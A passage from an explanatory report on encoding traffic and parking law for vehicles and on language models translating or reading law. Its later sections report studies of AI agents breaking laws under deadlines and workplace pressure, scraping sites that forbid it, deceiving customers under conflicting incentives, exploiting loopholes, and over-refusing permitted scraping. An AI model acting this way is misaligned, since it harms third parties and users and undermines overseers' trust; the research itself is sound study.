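This formula contains no numbers, but a computer needs one to evaluate "near". Esterle and colleagues call writing the formula codification and defining its terms concretisation. In their tests, "near" meant within 3 metres and "accelerating" meant gaining speed at more than 0.5 m/s². German law also requires an overtaking driver to drive substantially faster than the vehicle being passed. A court had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and the researchers used that figure for cars because they had found no other.

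They then checked the rules against recorded traffic. In the German recordings, drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time. In both the German and the Chinese recordings, about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Some of these breaches may come from errors in the definitions rather than from the drivers, since the same tests had already exposed such errors. Recordings like these are an easy way to check grounding, because if almost every driver seems to break a rule, its threshold is probably wrong.

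The study contributes less on unobservable rules. Its speed-limit rule amounts to `□(speed ≤ limit)`, and the difficult part is finding the value of `limit`. Esterle and colleagues assume that value "to be available", along with the type of road, and leave signs and lane markings out of the analysis. The assumption is reasonable in a study of overtaking, but a vehicle would have to get the limit from some other source before it could apply the formula.

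### A rule adviser that a car can query

In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) put the rules in a separate program, RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), that any manufacturer's car could consult. They went through all 307 rules of the British Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 coded ones. Some rules needed several coded versions, and others, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, needed none.

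The car sends RoTRA three things: a context ("standard" or "emergency"), a list of what it believes about its surroundings, and a list of what it intends to do. RoTRA returns a list of actions with the label "must" or "should". One of the coded rules concerns fog lights:

`rule(r226b, standard, [visibilityClear], [], [must-fog_lights_off])`

A rule applies if the context matches and every belief and intention in the rule appears in the car's lists. If a car has left the fog and reports `visibilityClear`, RoTRA returns the instruction to switch off the fog lights, and the car decides what to do with it. A query about approaching a red light took about a millisecond.

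If the car fails to report a belief, the matching method drops every rule that depends on it, and the reply does not show that anything is missing. For example, a car that has not detected fog gets no instruction to turn on its headlights. An empty result from a traffic database poses a similar problem. Collenette and colleagues assume that the car's beliefs are reliable and honestly reported, but they acknowledge that neither is certain, citing Volkswagen cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. A safer design would have the adviser list the facts it needs and require an answer of true, false or unknown for each.

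Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA in a simple grid world with traffic lights, a slow vehicle to overtake and a right turn across oncoming traffic. A car that followed all the advice behaved well. One that obeyed only the "must" instructions stayed in the overtaking lane after passing the slow vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming cars. The researchers would have failed it in a driving test, although they consider its driving technically legal. The tests did not include mistaken beliefs, the kind of error that reduced the robot arm's compliance from 93% to 64.7%.

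RoTRA also leaves the car to resolve conflicts between instructions. Other systems act on the rule directly. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes one that also uses pruning, but on whole manoeuvres. It removes overtaking from the car's options when it detects a no-passing zone.

Their survey of the field finds that most projects cover only part of the traffic code, such as motorway driving. Schmid, Schallau and colleagues (2025), in *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)*, trace some of the difficulty to the German code's vague wording, unstated assumptions and requirements without quantities. Manas and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet guarantee what a car will do when several obscure rules apply at once. The number of situations to check grows quickly with the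 number of beliefs. RoTRA's query about the red light contained 15 beliefs, which allow 32,768 combinations if each can be true or false, and 30 beliefs would allow more than a billion.

A car must switch traffic rules as soon as it crosses a border. Manas and colleagues point out that turning right on red is legal in most American states but not in some other countries. Common formats for traffic rules would help with the switch, but they would help less with grounding, because the car must still establish which side of the border it is on.

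### Permits, licences and other facts in records

*A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) uses an example that depends largely on unobservable facts, a section of the California Vehicle Code on testing autonomous cars. The person in the car must have the right class of licence and be employed or designated by the manufacturer. The manufacturer must hold $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. The person must also be in the driver's seat, which a camera could confirm, but the licence, the designation and the insurance exist only in records.

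Constant and colleagues propose that the car weigh its evidence by probability. In their worked example, the car has to decide whether it is on a public road. It starts with a probability of 30%, then takes account of map data and a sensor reading:

```
after the map data:        (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)           ≈ 0.63
after the sensor reading:  (0.63 × 0.55) / (0.63 × 0.55 + 0.37 × 0.45)     ≈ 0.68
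```

The car then adopts the more probable answer and applies the rule as if that answer were certain. This is a sensible way to combine conflicting signs of what kind of road the car is on, though a 68% probability leaves nearly one chance in three of applying the rule wrongly. The method works poorly for insurance, because a car should not infer from circumstantial evidence that its manufacturer is probably insured when the state's motor vehicle department holds the proof.

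The van can obtain a recorded fact by querying the responsible authority's register or by carrying a signed credential, a short statement from the authority such as "the vehicle with this registration number may use loading bays in this zone until 31 December". The van or an inspector checks the credential's signature in the same way that the van checks the signature on a traffic record.

A register shows whether the permit is currently valid, but checking it requires a connection and reveals to the register's keeper where and when the van checked. A credential works offline, but it may still look valid after the council has withdrawn the permit. The council can limit this problem by issuing credentials that last one day, so a withdrawal takes effect by the next morning.

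The software also needs a rule for a permit that ends while the van is using it. Waldner and colleagues created a similar situation by adding a rule, three steps into each episode, that required the arm to return the cube to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 episodes the cube was in the centre when the rule took effect, and in 112 of these a green sign had permitted it to be there. Under a duty to leave, the arm moved the cube into a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 episodes. A van needs longer than that, particularly with its doors open and a pallet on the tail lift, so the council should specify a grace period.

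Records contain only what somebody has entered, and they have to match the actual situation. A permit for one vehicle does not cover the hired van that replaces it for a week, even if the operator copies the credential across. In Britain the vehicle register lists a keeper, who need not be the owner. No public register contains the purpose of a trip. If an order reserved the bay for deliveries, the van would have to rely on the operator's own schedule, and the operator has an interest in showing that the trip is a delivery. A signed schedule could still be false, but it would give an inspector something to check against the customer's receipt.

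### Illustration: how errors multiply

Results from the robot-arm experiment slightly improve the earlier calculation, which gave all five steps the same invented success rate. The first three figures below are still invented. The last two come from the arm, which had a different task, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate for any real vehicle.

| Step | Chance that it comes out right | Origin of the figure |
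|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 98% | Invented |
| Interpretation | 95% | Invented |
| Delivery | 92% | Invented |
| Grounding | 95% | Arm with a safety margin, relative to perfect perception (88.7 / 93) |
| Constraint on action | 93% | Arm with perfect perception |

`0.98 × 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 0.76`

All five steps succeed together about 76% of the time, although no single step fails more than 8% of the time. Without the safety margin, grounding would succeed 70% of the time (64.7 / 93), and all five steps would succeed together about 56% of the time.

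The multiplication assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Real errors probably cluster. A council that is slow to update its records may also be slow to repaint its bays, so delivery and grounding would tend to fail on the same streets. All five steps would come out right 92 times in 100, the rate of the weakest step, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and 73 times in 100 if they never overlapped.

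Grounding and encoding errors also recur differently. A 5% failure rate in grounding might affect any stop on any day. With a 2% failure rate in encoding, two orders in a hundred are wrong, and every van that uses one gets the wrong rule until somebody corrects it. A failed step does not always lead to a breach. If the van's estimated position and the parking hours it has on record are both wrong, the two errors may cancel out and leave it lawfully parked.

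The rates must also refer to the same unit. While the centre was forbidden, the law-constrained arm moved the cube into it on only 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, yet it broke the prohibition in about 35% of episodes. An episode contains several decisions, and its score also counts a cube that only clips the cell in passing. To get real figures for a fleet, an operator would have to follow one set of stops through all five steps, because rates from separate studies cannot show which errors occur together.

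## Language models as translators and readers of law

Encoding and interpreting law requires people who can read legal texts closely, and a country with hundreds of thousands of parking orders has too few such people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could do some of this work in two ways. A model can translate a statute into code, which people check before a van or an office runs it. Or an agent built on a language model can read the legal text directly and decide what it may do.

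### Drafting, reviewing and running Article 6

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) follows one provision from text to running program. Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lists six grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data. PROLEG is a version of Prolog that keeps general rules and exceptions apart. The work had four stages:

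1. Drafting. A customised ChatGPT-5 received one prompt with five instructions. It had to find the relevant recitals (the regulation's explanatory paragraphs), find the related articles, combine everything into one detailed rule, restate that rule in "if-then" form and write it as a Prolog program. The researchers asked for Prolog because models know it better, and converted the result to PROLEG afterwards.
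2. Legal review. Lawyers compared the if-then rules with the regulation.
3. Code review. PROLEG specialists looked for mismatched names, gaps in the logic and distortions of the text.
4. Execution. Another team invented cases, entered the facts and ran the corrected program, which displays each step of its reasoning.

In one case a bank collects personal data with its customers' consent and uses the data for marketing. A customer withdraws consent, but the bank wants to carry on. In simplified notation:

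```
lawful(use)  IF  consent(customer, use)
EXCEPTION        withdrawn(customer, use)
```

The program establishes that the customer consented, then that the exception applies, and concludes that the use is unlawful. That conclusion is correct as long as none of the other five grounds applies. For example, the bank may have a legal duty to keep some of the data, but if this fact is missing from the program, the program will treat it as false.

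The model's draft had the right general shape, but the reviewers found errors that would not have stopped it from running:

- Under the regulation, making a service conditional on unnecessary consent is one factor, "inter alia", in deciding whether the consent was free. The model made it decisive.
- An organisation may process data before signing a contract if the person requested the steps that require it. The model left out the request in one sub-rule.
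- The model added the phrase "without an EU legal mandate", which does not appear in the text.
- It inserted the regulation's general principles into the rule on contracts but not into the other rules, although they apply to all processing.

The first error makes the law stricter, and the second could let a company process the data of someone who never asked it for anything.

Some of the criticism seems harsh. The lawyers wanted each rule to follow a single article, with related articles in sub-rules, which is a form of isomorphism. But the prompt required the model to merge related provisions into one rule, so it probably caused part of the disorder. The lawyers also objected that the model limited "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, when the term might also cover property. The model's narrower reading is at least defensible, because the prompt required it to use the recitals,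 and Recital 46 of the regulation refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person.

When the researchers repeated the prompt, the model found slightly different sets of related provisions. For consent, it found the main provisions but missed Articles 22 and 49, which also deal with explicit consent. A reviewer who checks only the draft will not notice a missing article, so the review has to start from the regulation.

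### Grading the translation

The PROLEG study describes kinds of error without counting them. Other projects report high scores, but they differ in what they count as correct.

Checking whether the code is syntactically valid is easy, but valid code can still misstate the law, for example by using the wrong tax rate. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o turned 13 American state laws on data breaches into Python. Nearly all the code compiled, and the model also did well at labelling the parts of each provision. Correct labels help an engineer find a duty, but they do not show that the program would decide a case correctly.

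Han, Takashima and Wei (2026), in *Law And Order*, used a stricter test on tax forms and their instructions. A program must have a counterpart for every cell and schedule of a form, and each counterpart must perform the calculation the instructions describe. A language model drafts the code, software checks the results against human-prepared tax returns, and the model repairs the cells that are wrong. The most advanced model achieved 66% accuracy on its own. With checking and repair, the programs got every cell right on 51 returns the researchers had held back.

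This is the strongest of these results, but a sample of 51 could still miss rare errors. If 6% of returns exposed a fault, a sample that size would miss it about 4% of the time (0.94⁵¹). The sample may also lack unusual combinations of income, which are edge cases like the heavy lorry with a permit. A tax form already breaks the authority's interpretation of the statute into small calculations. The council's order has no such form, so someone would first have to interpret the order and break it down in the same way.

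*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) obtained its best results when people had translated the statute into Prolog beforehand. It also found that newer models were much better at translating the statute themselves, and that OpenAI's o3 was relatively strong. Hand translation may therefore become less necessary, though people would still need a reliable standard to check the models' translations against.

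The standard for grading coded legal rules is often another program. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), which concerns the legal status of small firms in South Korea, observes that earlier projects compared coded rules with an agency's own code, a calculator, other encodings or a single official outcome. If France's old family-benefits software had been the standard, a model that reproduced it perfectly, including its error, would have received full marks. Records of real outcomes under successive versions of the law are a better test, provided the same faulty software did not produce them.

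### The case for agents that read the law

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that computers can now interpret open-textured language. Legal scholars used to assume otherwise, and imagined a law-abiding machine as one with a small, fixed set of rules in its code. Language models can already reason about statutes with some reliability and search the web for current law. A capable agent could therefore cover far more law than anyone could code by hand, by finding the relevant laws, applying them, keeping up with amendments and consulting a lawyer in hard cases.

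O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to design agents that obey. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever this serves the user's interests. A henchman may look law-abiding for long periods, like a drug smuggler who never speeds because a traffic stop could expose the cargo. The danger is greatest in government, where henchmen would carry out unlawful orders that human officials might refuse. They would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it in government.

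They give priority to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and would let an agent take some legal risks rather than require perfect obedience to every law. This suits a general-purpose office agent but helps less with the loading bay, because a local parking order is the kind of niche rule they rank lower. A henchman would also have the strongest incentive to break unobservable rules, since its user faces no penalty for a breach that nobody notices.

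Their argument about reading is convincing, but an agent that can explain a law may still break it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that most evaluations measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks. Researchers have only recently begun to give agents ordinary work and check whether they stay within the law.

### Why agents break the law

The results of such tests are hard to interpret because an agent can break the same law for different reasons:

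| Failure | Example with a marketing email | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not notice that a law applies | It sends the email without considering consent | Deliver the rule, or make the agent search for it |
| It misreads the law | It treats an old purchase as consent to everything | Better interpretation, tested on known cases |
| It knowingly breaks the law | It recognises that consent is missing and sends the email to meet a sales target | Different training, or a block outside the agent's control |

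Noticing comes first for an unobservable rule, since an agent cannot misread or defy a rule it has not found.

Some tests let the agent see the fact that determines whether an act is legal. In *Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, Hilal Aka, Joe Kwon and Noam Kolt used four corporate-law scenarios in which context makes a routine act unlawful, such as editing documents during an investigation. The best models consistently refused the unlawful requests and carried out the lawful ones. Results varied considerably between models and scenarios, and reasoning models did better.

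Agents did much worse when the requests gave them no reason to think about the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 600 harmless-looking office requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection, copyright and consumer protection. The share of lawful runs ranged from 38% for Qwen3 14B to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates may be too low, because the researchers discarded every run in which the model did not use the necessary tool, including any in which it stopped to ask a question. In one category, they discarded about 70% of the runs.

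### Website terms as unobservable rules

The closest test to an unobservable rule concerns contract terms. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) asked six agents to scrape (automatically collect content from) the landing pages of popular websites, of which 1,626 prohibit scraping and 269 do not. An agent could find the prohibition in the site's terms of service or in robots.txt, a small file that lists where automated visitors may not go, but may see neither if it looks only at the landing page.

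When told simply to scrape the page, five of the six agents almost never refrained from scraping sites that prohibited it, and the sixth, Grok, refrained on 11% of those sites. Reminding the agents that most websites have legal terms did not improve compliance. Whether such terms bind a visitor who never clicked "accept" is disputed in American law, so these results measure how often agents ignored a site's stated terms and may overstate how often they breached a contract.

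When given links to both documents, most agents fetched them, but few then obeyed. GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, yet complied on only 14% of the sites. The test itself may explain part of this gap. About 30% of the sites block automated visitors, so some agents may have received an error page instead of the terms. An agent also failed if it fetched the landing page at any point, even before reading the terms. Even if every blocked request failed, GPT-5.2 would still have had the terms for about half of the sites.

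Imperial and colleagues then sampled 1,260 violations and found that the agent had stated a reason in 535. In 70% of those, the agent disregarded the terms and said that robots.txt allowed scraping. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as permitting scraping. In fewer than 1%, it treated the terms as not binding. This suggests poor legal reading more than defiance, though more than half of the sampled violations had no stated reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

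On 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, the terms prohibit scraping but robots.txt does not. The agents checked robots.txt, found no restriction and took this as permission, as a van might if a traffic database returned no results. Publishing only some rules as data may therefore make an agent less careful about the rest, unless the data includes a statement of what it leaves out.

Pasting the text of both documents into the prompt made a large difference. A useful measure is how much more often an agent left a prohibited site alone than a permitted one:

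| Who decided, and under what instruction | Left prohibited sites alone | Left permitted sites alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, strong legal warning with the text | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
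| Claude Opus 4.6, told to ignore the terms | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |

The last row shows the highest compliance rate but the least understanding of the rule, because Claude refused almost every request whether or not the site allowed scraping. The 180 people in the comparison were similarly cautious. They broke fewer prohibitions than the agents given a plain request, but also passed up many sites they were allowed to scrape.

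Adding legal text helped much less in two other tests. It made a negligible difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the experiment by Lichkovski and colleagues. In a test on American employment law, it added almost nothing to an instruction that already named the relevant statutes. One plausible explanation is that models learn major statutes during training but have probably never learned the terms of an individual website, though the tests also differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, providing the text matters most for local rules such as parking orders, which an agent is unlikely to know already.

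### Breaking the law under pressure

The employment test also shows how a workplace instruction can lead a model to break a law it appears to know. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) asked 18 models to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the questions, such as "Are you pregnant?", were labeled unlawful under US federal law. Nine attorneys checked the list and agreed with 87% of these labels, so a few are debatable.

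When given only a job description, every model chose few unlawful questions, at most 6.6% of its selection. The researchers then added a company policy requiring interviewers to assess personal matters. The share of unlawful questions chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, rose from 0% to 63.4%, or about 16 of the 25 questions. A random choice would include about six. The share chosen by human resources professionals rose from 1.2% to 11.6%, or about three questions. Half of the models did worse than the professionals once the policy was added.

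A short instruction to comply, with the names of the statutes, reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across four kinds of pressure from 36.9% to 1.2%, so the model evidently had the knowledge it needed. Its earlier choices still may not have been knowing violations, because a model can have learned a rule and fail to apply it when a memo draws attention elsewhere. To distinguish a knowing violation from such a failure, a test must first establish that the model knows the rule. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) takes this approach with simulated customer service. A real written rule determines what the customer is owed, the company would prefer to give something else, and a false answer counts as deception only if the model knew the right one.

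Newer models resisted the pressure better. When a memo said that the company's insurer required candidates without pre-existing conditions, 41.7% of the questions GPT-4o-mini chose were unlawful, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero under all the memos. But doing well in one test does not guarantee lawful behaviour in another. LARA, a test developed by Aithos, places agents in simulated workplaces where they can reach their goal only by breaking the EU's AI Act or its privacy law. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* reports that average compliance across twelve models ranged from 7% to 54%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest.

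LARA's scenarios are designed to reward a breach, so these rates don't represent everyday work, but they show that an instruction can have little effect once it conflicts with the goal. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a follow-up with newer models, reports 70% compliance for the best model and no more than 39% for open-weight models. All the models also took actions that their developers' usage policies forbid, at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

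Deadlines are a more ordinary source of pressure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared twelve models acting for a business. When no instruction required compliance, a deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Stating the size of the fine made some models less compliant, because they treated it as a business cost. An operator could get the same result by telling a delivery agent the price of a parking ticket and the cost of a late parcel.

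### What models report about themselves

In *Why AIs (Might) Obey the Law* (featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week*, 2026), Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt asked language models directly about obedience. They adapted a survey in which the American psychologist Tom Tyler asked people how far they complied with the law and why. Tyler considered four reasons: fear of punishment, morality, the disapproval of others and a sense of obligation to obey.

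Sachdeva and Kolt ran three studies with nine models. In the first, the models answered as if they were human respondents, and most of their answers resembled those of Tyler's average person. They differed sharply from each other only on the obligation to obey. In the second, the researchers assigned the models a race, gender or other background, which changed the answers substantially and sometimes produced stereotypes. In the third, the models answered as AI systems about tasks they might perform. All reported near-complete compliance, though some expressed a strong duty to obey and others were more neutral.

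Those reports are hard to reconcile with agents that ignored nearly every website's terms. The studies used different tasks, so the gap between what models report and what agents do can't be measured exactly, but there are good reasons to expect one. A survey question about the law prompts the model to consider the law, whereas the instruction "scrape the landing page" does not. The survey also sets no deadline or sales target that could conflict with obedience. Tyler's respondents could recall their own conduct, including illegal parking, while a model answering a survey usually has no record of what it did as an agent. In the second study, answers also changed with the assigned background, which makes them weak evidence of a stable disposition.

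The survey is more useful for comparing the reasons models give. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes obeying because of sanctions from taking an "internal point of view", in which an agent accepts the law as a guide to its conduct. An agent that takes this view should comply even when nobody is watching, and might respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Researchers can establish whether a model is such an agent only by observing its behaviour, preferably when it has no sign that anyone will check.

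### Finding loopholes

An agent can also follow the wording of a law exactly and still defeat its purpose. Shapiro (2026) argues in *Posting Through the Singularity* that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them.

Suppose the council's order lets any vehicle use the loading bay for up to ten minutes. A van could stay for nine minutes, drive round the block and return, repeating this all morning. A person might think of this but would soon tire of it. A route-planning agent that searches for the cheapest lawful schedule could find this loophole without being asked to look for one, and every van in the fleet could use it the next day. British councils often prevent this by adding "no return within one hour".

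Researchers in Germany have tried such a search on their country's legal system. Using language models, they identified what they call a substantial number of vulnerabilities that, to their knowledge, had not been recorded before. They published only those they thought would not cause serious harm if used. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, presents their work as a demonstration of a danger he had described in 2021. The researchers point out that courts absorb most exploits through interpretation and that few loopholes used to surface. Easier searching could expose more loopholes, and courts might then receive more cases than they can handle.

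The extent of the threat depends on whether the loopholes would survive in court. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, for example, the court refused to let a murderer inherit despite the wording of the statute. A coded rule offers no such protection while it is running. The van's program would approve the nine-minute trick every time, and a judge would see it only if someone brought a case.

Drafters can use the same methods before a law takes effect. Shapiro begins with model checkers, programs that search software for faults, which Microsoft used to test device drivers before releasing them. A language model reading law may need help from formal logic. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o could analyse a known inconsistency in the US tax code when the prompt pointed towards it, but struggled to find it without expert guidance. After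 the researchers refined and tested the Prolog rules it drafted, a program could detect the inconsistency reliably. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the German results suggest that newer ones need less direction.

### Text, code or both

For the loading bay, an operator could let a model read the order at every stop, run a coded rule, or have a model draft the code for people to check:

| | Model reads the text | Hand-coded rule | Model drafts, people check, program decides |
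|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any law it can find, vague terms included | Only what someone has coded | More than hand coding, limited by checking |
| Consistency | Can vary with wording, pressure and repetition | Same facts, same answer | Same facts, same answer |
| Auditability | Stated reasons, which may be missing or misleading | Each step is traceable | Each step is traceable, along with the corrections |
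| Speed of a decision | Often seconds | Milliseconds | Milliseconds, after a slower preparation |

Reading the law has a clear advantage in coverage over coding it. An agent that handles contracts, photographs and emails may encounter hundreds of laws in a week, and nobody will have coded most of them. An agent that reads the law can also form a view on a phrase like "reasonably necessary", whereas a program needs a number or an answer from outside.

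Coded rules are better when the same decision recurs. A program such as RoTRA, the Highway Code adviser, returns an answer almost at once, whereas a language model may take seconds, which is too long in moving traffic. An operator could ask the model about each street the night before and store the answers, but the stored answers would then function as coded rules and need the same tests.

Code is also easier to audit. Imperial and colleagues found a stated reason in only 42.5% of the violations they sampled. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* warns that reviewing a model's written reasoning is a weaker safeguard for some models than for others, and that compliance rates do not show which ones. For those models, it recommends fixed checks outside the model. Such a check could stop an agent from sending a marketing email to anyone whose name is not in the consent register, whatever the agent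 had concluded about the law.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues for combining language models with formal rules because frontier models fail on chains of legal exceptions. The company Aethis is trying out the paper's system in British immigration work, where the software prepares an eligibility assessment and a solicitor decides. Aethis has a commercial interest in the paper's comparison, but logic is a sensible way to handle exceptions to exceptions because a formal system applies every exception written into it.

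A model can also supply the facts while fixed rules decide the outcome. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer questions about a situation, first on whether the law applies, then on general principles and detailed provisions. The model must also identify missing facts. Rules with set priorities then turn the answers into an assessment. On existing tests for the GDPR and the AI Act, this method did better than earlier ones without further training of the models.

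Asking first whether a law applies addresses the failure that matters most for unobservable rules, and listing the unknown facts keeps the agent from treating a missing record as a "no". An email agent with such a list could see that it does not know whether the recipient has consented, and check before sending anything. But the questions cover only the laws that somebody chose to include, so the agent would still miss a local rule that was left out.

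Language models could reduce that gap by reading documents that vehicles cannot use now, such as the PDF orders in Sweden's national collection. A model could draft a structured record from each order, software could reject records with impossible dates or locations, and staff could check a sample against the original orders. Old orders in England that exist only on paper could go through the same process once a council has found and scanned them.

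## Where human interpretation remains necessary

After a language model turns an old parking order into a record, somebody still has to decide whether the record states the law correctly. Two claims support leaving that decision to people. The first is that machines do not interpret the law well enough, and the second is that even a machine that did would have no authority to settle what the law means.

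An adjudicator who hears an appeal against a parking ticket can cancel it. A law professor has no such power, even if the professor knows parking law better. The adjudicator's decision stands, even if it is mistaken, unless someone overturns it.

The evidence for the competence claim is changing. Newer language models translate statutes better than older ones and give in less often when pressured to break the law. If they come to read law as well as lawyers do, little of the claim will remain beyond the fact that a parking order does not show whether a particular permit has lapsed.

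The claim about authority would still hold, but it only rules out treating a reading of the law by an autonomous van, its manufacturer or a ministry's coders as final. The van can still interpret the law, as officials, lawyers and drivers do every day without any power to settle its meaning. It needs some reading to act on, which a court may later reject.

The claim also does not prove that a human must always have the final word, because legislatures choose who decides disputes and one could give a machine power over small ones. A court's authority is acceptable because judges hear both sides, give reasons and answer to a higher court, and even a highly accurate machine would need substitutes for these.

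### Decisions that need authority

At six points between the council's order and the van's behaviour, a model could do much of the work, but someone with authority has to settle the matter:

| Decision | What a capable model could do | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reading while encoding | List the possible meanings of "weekday" | The coder for now, and a court if someone disputes it |
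| Approving the official code | Test the code against the order and past cases | The public body responsible for the code |
| Exercising discretion | Summarise a request for an hour to unload a piano | The parking manager |
| Resolving a conflict between rules | Notice that a permit and a street closure clash | The rule-maker, if it has set a priority, and otherwise a court |
| Granting an exemption | Check the applicant's documents | The council, if the law lets it grant one |
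| Correcting the code after a judgment | Draft the change and find the affected records | The public body responsible for the code, subject to the courts |

Coders who write a rule also choose its meaning, and in practice the same team may decide when the program will stop and involve a person. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter from COHUBICOL, a European research project on law and computation, Diver objects on constitutional grounds that this gives one group too much power. Diver quotes Francis Bennion, an authority on statutory interpretation, who held that declaring an enactment's legal meaning is "the function of the court alone". Adding a human reviewer does not solve the problem if the coders chose which cases reach the reviewer. For example, if they assumed that "weekday" includes bank holidays, the program will never refer a bank holiday to anyone.

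The objection is strongest when a government enforces its own code. A manufacturer's coders exercise no public power, and anyone their van obstructs can challenge their interpretation of the law in court, if they can find out what it was.

### Whether coded law should have legal force

Governments that publish rules as data or code usually give the text priority, as England does with its traffic orders. The OECD consultation adds that official code should neither affect how people interpret the law nor decide individual cases. Under a more ambitious approach, drafters write the text and the code together. UNSW Allens Hub, a technology-law centre in Sydney, describes the two versions as legally equivalent, provided readers apply the relevant rules of interpretation to each. Equal status would let the van rely on the code without checking the order. But if the versions differed, as they did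 in New Zealand's rebate formula, a court would have to choose which one to treat as the law.

Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes concluded that New Zealand's Parliament should not pass legislation in code. According to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), which summarises their report, they fear that doing so would undermine the judiciary and give the executive too much power. They do not object to coded models that remain subordinate to written law. They recommend redrafting the Resource Management Act, the country's main planning statute, with coding in mind, because they expect computers to handle as much of the application process as possible.

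Some New Zealand statutes already let agencies make decisions with "automated electronic systems". Barraclough and his co-authors want Parliament to give more guidance on judging whether such a system is reliable, including whether it applies a sound reading of the law. They also criticised a bill for a compulsory internet filter. The bill left agencies to decide how the filter would work, and nobody had yet written the procedures for challenging it.

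Diver goes further and argues that coded rules should "never be given legal effect" as long as courts work with text. But Diver recognises that code can govern people without legal force. If a benefits office follows a program's answer and the claimant does not know that it is only one interpretation, the program's answer settles the case. The legal scholar Andrew Le Sueur therefore proposes treating such a program as the law and bringing it under democratic control.

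An autonomous vehicle makes this problem worse. COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism* points out that even people in a tyranny have some room to interpret or disobey a rule after reading it. A planner that deletes every route into the loading bay leaves no such room, whatever the legal status of its code.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called AULA (Autonomy Under Law Architecture), which pairs ordinary legal text with executable clauses that need not restate it. In one example, a contract requires an agent that buys cinema tickets to act "as a good agent". The paired clause requires it to check in five times in every 24 hours to ask how many tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. While the agent is running, the executable clause determines what it may do. In a later dispute, the ordinary text prevails unless the parties agreed otherwise.

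Pairing the ordinary text of a rule with an executable clause is a good answer to the objection that nobody can code a word like "reasonable", because the clause does not try to define the word. For example, an operator could pair "reasonably necessary to unload" with an instruction to leave after ten minutes or ask for more time. But obeying the clause does not prove that the agent obeyed the law. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could stay within its spending limit and deal only with approved firms while misleading customers about prices. To catch such conduct, the parties can name a person or a model to compare each proposed act with the ordinary text.

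AULA works mainly through contracts, so it can bind an operator and its customers, but it cannot settle what the council's order means for a permit holder who has not signed one. It also has not been shown to work in practice, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

A legislature could give official code a more limited effect by protecting operators from penalties when they follow it in good faith. The legal text would still determine whether the van may use the bay, and courts would still interpret it. This is more than Diver would allow, but it would give councils a financial reason to find errors in their code. It would not help a permit holder who arrives to find the bay full.

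Jersey's markup project uses code to help the people who already have authority, in ways that don't require anyone to treat the code as law. According to the States Assembly's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), the markup can help drafters spot errors before a law passes, politicians check that a draft does what they want, and courts find their way through complex provisions.

### Correcting the code after a judgment

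Suppose the official code counts a bank holiday as a weekday, so the van drives past the loading bay on Monday 3 May 2027. In September the High Court rules that the restriction does not apply on bank holidays. The judges write in prose, so a coder, probably working for the government, has to interpret their ruling before changing the program. Diver warns of an infinite regress in which the coder determines what the ruling means, even though the court has the authority to decide.

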